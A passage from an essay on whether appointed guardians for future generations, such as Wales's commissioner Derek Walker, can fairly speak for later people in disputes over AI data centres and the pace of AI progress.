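Future generations did not choose Derek Walker and cannot dismiss him. Critics of such offices argue that their holders promote their own politics and attribute them to people who can't disagree. Walker supported his call for a pause with a poll in which 66 percent of people in Wales were concerned about data centres' use of natural resources, but that is evidence about people alive today. A different guardian could say that later generations would want the data centres because they would benefit from the medicines and wealth that AI might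 produce.

Guardianship offers a partial answer. A court can appoint a guardian for a baby without knowing what career the baby will want, because every baby needs food and safety. A guardian for future people could likewise argue only for things almost anyone would need, such as a working society and the ability to reverse their predecessors' mistakes. Such a guardian would have a stronger case against a permanent loss of human control than against a data centre that uses a lot of water.

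The Future Design experiments also offer some evidence that the role of speaking for future people matters, and not only who fills it. Ordinary participants took this role, and that was enough to change what groups decided. But the role gave them no information about which risks later people would accept in return for which benefits.

That question is central to the dispute over AI. Bostrom, Trammell and Aschenbrenner all care about humanity's long-term future, yet a guardian who had read only Bostrom's early work would put safety far ahead of speed, while one who had read only Trammell and Aschenbrenner might ask for faster progress. Parliament could appoint guardians with opposing views, or require a single guardian to publish the best case against each recommendation. It could also limit the office to demanding evidence and short delays, so that a mistaken guardian could do less harm.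 For dangers that could arrive within a few years, the guardian can often avoid guessing by arguing on behalf of today's children, who clearly have an interest in surviving.
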